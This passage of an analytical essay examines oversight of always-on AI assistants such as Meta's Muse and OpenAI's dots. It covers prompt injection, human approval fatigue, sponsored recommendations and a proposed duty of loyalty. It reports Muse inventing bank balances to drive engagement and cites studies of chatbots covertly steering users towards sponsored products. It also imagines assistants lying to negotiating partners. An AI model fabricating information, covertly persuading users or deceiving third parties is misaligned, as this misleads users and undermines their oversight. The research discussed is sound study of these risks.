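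Muse has a second agent, Sentinel, which runs separately on the same virtual machine. Meta says that nothing Muse does reaches the internet unless Sentinel approves it, and that Sentinel asks the user for permission when needed. This could protect people from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions for an agent in an email or web page. If a page told Muse to send the attacker the user's tax return, and Muse obeyed, Sentinel could still block the transfer. However, Mathrubhumi reports that such attacks occasionally got past Muse's guardrails in tests before the launch. OpenAI also describes a separate check before dots act.

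A check on outgoing actions won't necessarily catch false or unwanted messages to the user. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) describes an employee who used Muse for weather and tide information when he went fishing. One of its messages also included the balances of two bank accounts. He had never discussed banking with Muse and feared that the balances were someone else's. Meta concluded that Muse had made them up. Invented balances are better than a leak, but they would still alarm a user who believed them.

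### How carefully do people review requests?

Approval settings work only if people consider what they approve. Much of the evidence comes from programmers, who have used agents for longer than Muse or dots have existed. Anthropic found that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approved about 93% of permission requests and paid less attention to each one as they saw more. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents that work with files. In 80 of them, users had switched on automatic approval, which some preferred to answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, some of which were also among the 80, the requests didn't make clear what the agent would do to the files.

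Users who approve every action may still be supervising their assistant. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites evidence that experienced users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt agents more often. They may have stopped reading every request and started watching for signs of trouble. This requires the user to watch the assistant as it runs, which they can't do if it works while they are asleep.

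A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless when they approve an assistant's requests. If 95% of requests are sensible, a perfectly careful person would approve 95% of all requests. To measure carelessness, researchers have to include requests that people should refuse.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers each judge 12 requests from an agent. Half the requests broke a restriction on the agent's work. For example, a user might say that an auditor may see only summary totals, and the agent might later ask to send the auditor a file called "report.csv" that contains the full invoices. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks harmless, so the request seems fine unless the reviewer knows what is in the file.

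With an ordinary approval box, people approved 55% of the requests they should have refused. This fell to 32.5% when they could see the original restriction and a log of the agent's earlier steps, and to 24.2% when the display also connected those steps to their combined effect. The last difference could be due to chance, but showing more of the relevant information clearly seemed to help. Even with the best display, people still approved almost a quarter of the forbidden requests, and they became slightly more likely to refuse legitimate ones.

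Perhaps people would do better if they set rules in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 Americans who didn't work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, calendar tasks and a trip to the airport. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. One group had to approve every action. A second group saw only the actions that an AI model passed on to them, including all seven unrequested ones. A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

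The table gives the share of requests that people approved for some of the unrequested actions:

| Unrequested action | Approved every action themselves | AI screened the actions | Set their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
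| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The rules gave people less protection, mainly because 81% of the rules were set to "ask", which only postponed the decision, and people then usually said yes. The figures in the last column are somewhat inflated because anyone who had chosen "never" didn't receive the request. But even counting every unrequested action, whether or not the agent asked about it, 60% went ahead in the group with rules, compared with 40% in the group that approved everything themselves. Setting rules didn't reliably save time either.

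Yan's participants had no real money or messages at stake, and some may have just liked the idea of a lounge pass. Yan also recruited extra people for the group with rules after the initial random assignment, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Still, participants in all three groups reported a high level of control, even though many had let the agent read someone's private messages. A company that measured control by asking users how they felt would learn very little about whether they had allowed this kind of access.

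Users of always-on assistants may find these decisions harder. Yan's participants had a list of goals to compare each action with. But a dot is meant to do things its owner didn't request, such as checking the price of an old television, so the owner has no original request to judge the refund against.

Fewer and clearer requests for approval would probably help. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of people who work in software, recommends showing an action's consequences and whether it can be reversed, and separating "not this time" from "never do this kind of thing". It also warns against treating repeated approval as a preference, because it may only reflect fatigue. An assistant could go further and delay actions that are hard to reverse. For example, it could wait an hour before sending a buyer the user's address, and tell the user how to cancel.

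### Who chooses the options?

Even someone who reads every request carefully sees only what the assistant proposes. If Muse offers to order Halloween costumes, its user can decline, but they didn't choose the subject or the shop, and they may never learn that the assistant could have suggested borrowing costumes from a neighbour. Approval boxes and activity records cover only the assistant's actions, so they miss much of the influence it has through what it mentions.

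The false bank balances show how a company's interests can affect that choice. According to Ma's summary of the Reuters report, a member of Meta's AI staff said Muse was probably inventing information because of built-in prompts meant to engage users between sessions. If so, Muse sometimes acted first because Meta wanted to bring people back to the app, not because its users needed something.

O'Neill and colleagues argue that no ethics assistant can be free of outside influence, however closely it follows its user's values. Other people design, build and advertise it, and markets and politics affect which assistants exist. Its designers make countless decisions that reflect their own values, many of which users can't see. The assistant also has to present options in some order, and it may leave out options its user would consider important. A user could avoid all this only by building the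 entire assistant themselves.

Some influence is deliberate, since people with commercial or political aims have an incentive to build assistants that steer users. O'Neill and colleagues doubt that users could detect this, even if they question the advice and can stop using the assistant whenever they like. If Flora's assistant recommends salmon, she can't easily tell whether the recommendation correctly applies her values, reflects the designers' views about fish, or is meant to help a company sell salmon.

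This argument seems right, but it applies to human advice too. Flora's friends also got their opinions about fish from somewhere. The argument doesn't show that all outside influence is equally bad, or that we can do nothing about the worst of it. An assistant whose designers care a little too much about carbon footprints is at least trying to help Flora, and she may notice the pattern. A secret payment, by contrast, gives the assistant a reason to recommend the salmon no matter how poorly it fits her values.

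### Sponsored recommendations

Chatbots can be very good at selling things. In two experiments reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book to receive. The researchers had randomly labelled a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, so people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time. Participants picked one 22.4% of the time with a search engine that gave sponsored books better placement, and 61.2% with a chatbot that tried to persuade them.

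Most people didn't notice the steering. Visible "Sponsored" labels, the usual remedy for hidden advertising, did not significantly reduce it. When the researchers told the model to hide its intentions, people detected them less than 10% of the time.

It is less clear that anyone was worse off. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) points out that Salvi and colleagues also had people choose between keeping their book and taking a dollar, and found no significant sign that the persuaded readers valued their books less. This is unsurprising, because sponsored books chosen at random should be about as good as the others. Real sponsors decide for themselves whether to pay for promotion, and some do so because their products cost more or sell badly without it. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an earlier test in which most of 23 language models, given only a gentle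 instruction to favour a sponsored flight, recommended it even though it cost about twice as much.

The same paper tests short requests that users could add to their questions to counter this. The most effective one cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47, on average, in ten open-source models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. This is encouraging for people who ask for advice, but someone who receives an unrequested suggestion has no question to add the request to. A standing rule such as "always show me the cheapest alternative" might work instead.

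An assistant can also influence a purchase through the questions it asks. *Selective Elicitation* studies this in a simulation with no human participants. Suppose an assistant asks someone about screen size and sound quality before recommending a television, but never about their budget. Even if every answer is honest and every feature it mentions is accurate, the person could still end up with an expensive television.

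People may also give too much weight to an assistant's apparent opinions. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,536 answers to shopping questions. ChatGPT expressed a personal preference for a product in 79% of the answers that recommended any, compared with 7% for Google's Gemini. Yet the recommended products often changed when the researchers repeated a question. This isn't evidence of sponsorship, but users would trust the recommendations less if they saw them change, and most users ask only once and don't see this.

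Meta says Muse doesn't share users' conversations or the data on their virtual machines with its advertising systems. This limits what advertisers can learn from Muse, but it doesn't rule out payments that affect what Muse recommends. Meta plans to offer a version later in 2026 in which only the user holds the key to their encrypted data. That would stop Meta from reading the data, but Meta would still write the software that gives the advice.

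OpenAI's safety page for dots has sections on security, sign-ins and rules for taking action, but none on advertising. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues name OpenAI among the companies that make money from AI through advertising, and dots launched in the UK with retail partners. This doesn't show that a dot favours a partner or an advertiser, but users have no simple way to check. A clear promise that payments never affect recommendations would at least give them something to hold the company to.

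Disputes between companies can also limit users' options. Ma reports that Amazon doesn't let Muse shop on its site and that JPMorgan Chase won't let agents act in its customers' accounts. Someone who relies on Muse for shopping may gradually buy more from the shops it can use, although nobody paid to steer them there. London and colleagues describe a similar effect, in which people drift towards the activities their assistant supports best and away from ones they value more.

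### A duty of loyalty

If users can't detect disloyal advice, the law could require companies to put users' interests before their own. London and colleagues propose this fiduciary duty because an assistant's help involves sensitive parts of people's lives, people who rely on it become vulnerable, and they can't effectively supervise whoever provides it. The experiments on approval requests support the third reason, since people approved many actions they should have refused, even when asked directly.

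Such a duty would forbid the assistant in London and colleagues' example, which orders groceries only from its manufacturer's business partners and so could affect what users enjoy eating and even their health. It would also forbid interrupting people just to bring them back to an app. Companies could still make money from subscriptions, which create little conflict, and could accept commissions if every shop paid the same rate or if they passed the commissions on to the user. Given how little the "Sponsored" labels helped, I think the duty should ban payments for favourable recommendations, not just require companies to disclose them.

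Enforcement is the weakest part of the proposal. A doctor or lawyer who betrays a client can lose their licence, and the client can sue. An assistant has no professional licence, so the duty would have to fall on the company. But users would struggle to prove a breach, because a single expensive recommendation is hard to tell from an honest mistake.

A regulator could do better by adapting Salvi and colleagues' method. It could set up test accounts, randomly vary which of several similar products were sponsored, and see whether the recommendations changed. It would need the company's cooperation and the legal power to demand it. Without a body that can run such tests, a duty of loyalty would be largely unenforceable.

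Loyalty wouldn't prevent misunderstandings, because even a perfectly loyal assistant could forget Ann's dietitian. It can also be unclear what loyalty requires. London and colleagues imagine that Ann has forbidden her assistant to tell anyone she recently smoked a cigarette, and that the assistant is helping with her doctor's appointment. Her wishes and her health may then conflict. The assistant should probably keep her secret but tell her why the doctor might need to know.

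A more serious objection is that an assistant loyal only to its user may harm other people. When Muse negotiates a sale, it could get a better price by inventing a rival buyer. An assistant could book tables at five restaurants so that its user could choose on the night, then cancel four at the last minute. If every assistant did this, restaurants would start demanding deposits and everyone would be worse off. An assistant that noticed a dinner host had stopped drinking might serve its user by telling him that she was probably pregnant.

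Doctors and lawyers don't owe their patients and clients unlimited loyalty. A lawyer may not lie to a court to win a case, and doctors must report some infectious diseases. An assistant could similarly be required to put its user ahead of the company that made it, but not ahead of everyone else. The company or lawmakers would then have to decide what the assistant must refuse to do, which is itself outside influence. But if those limits were public, users could read them and argue for changing them, which they can't do with a sponsor's secret payment.
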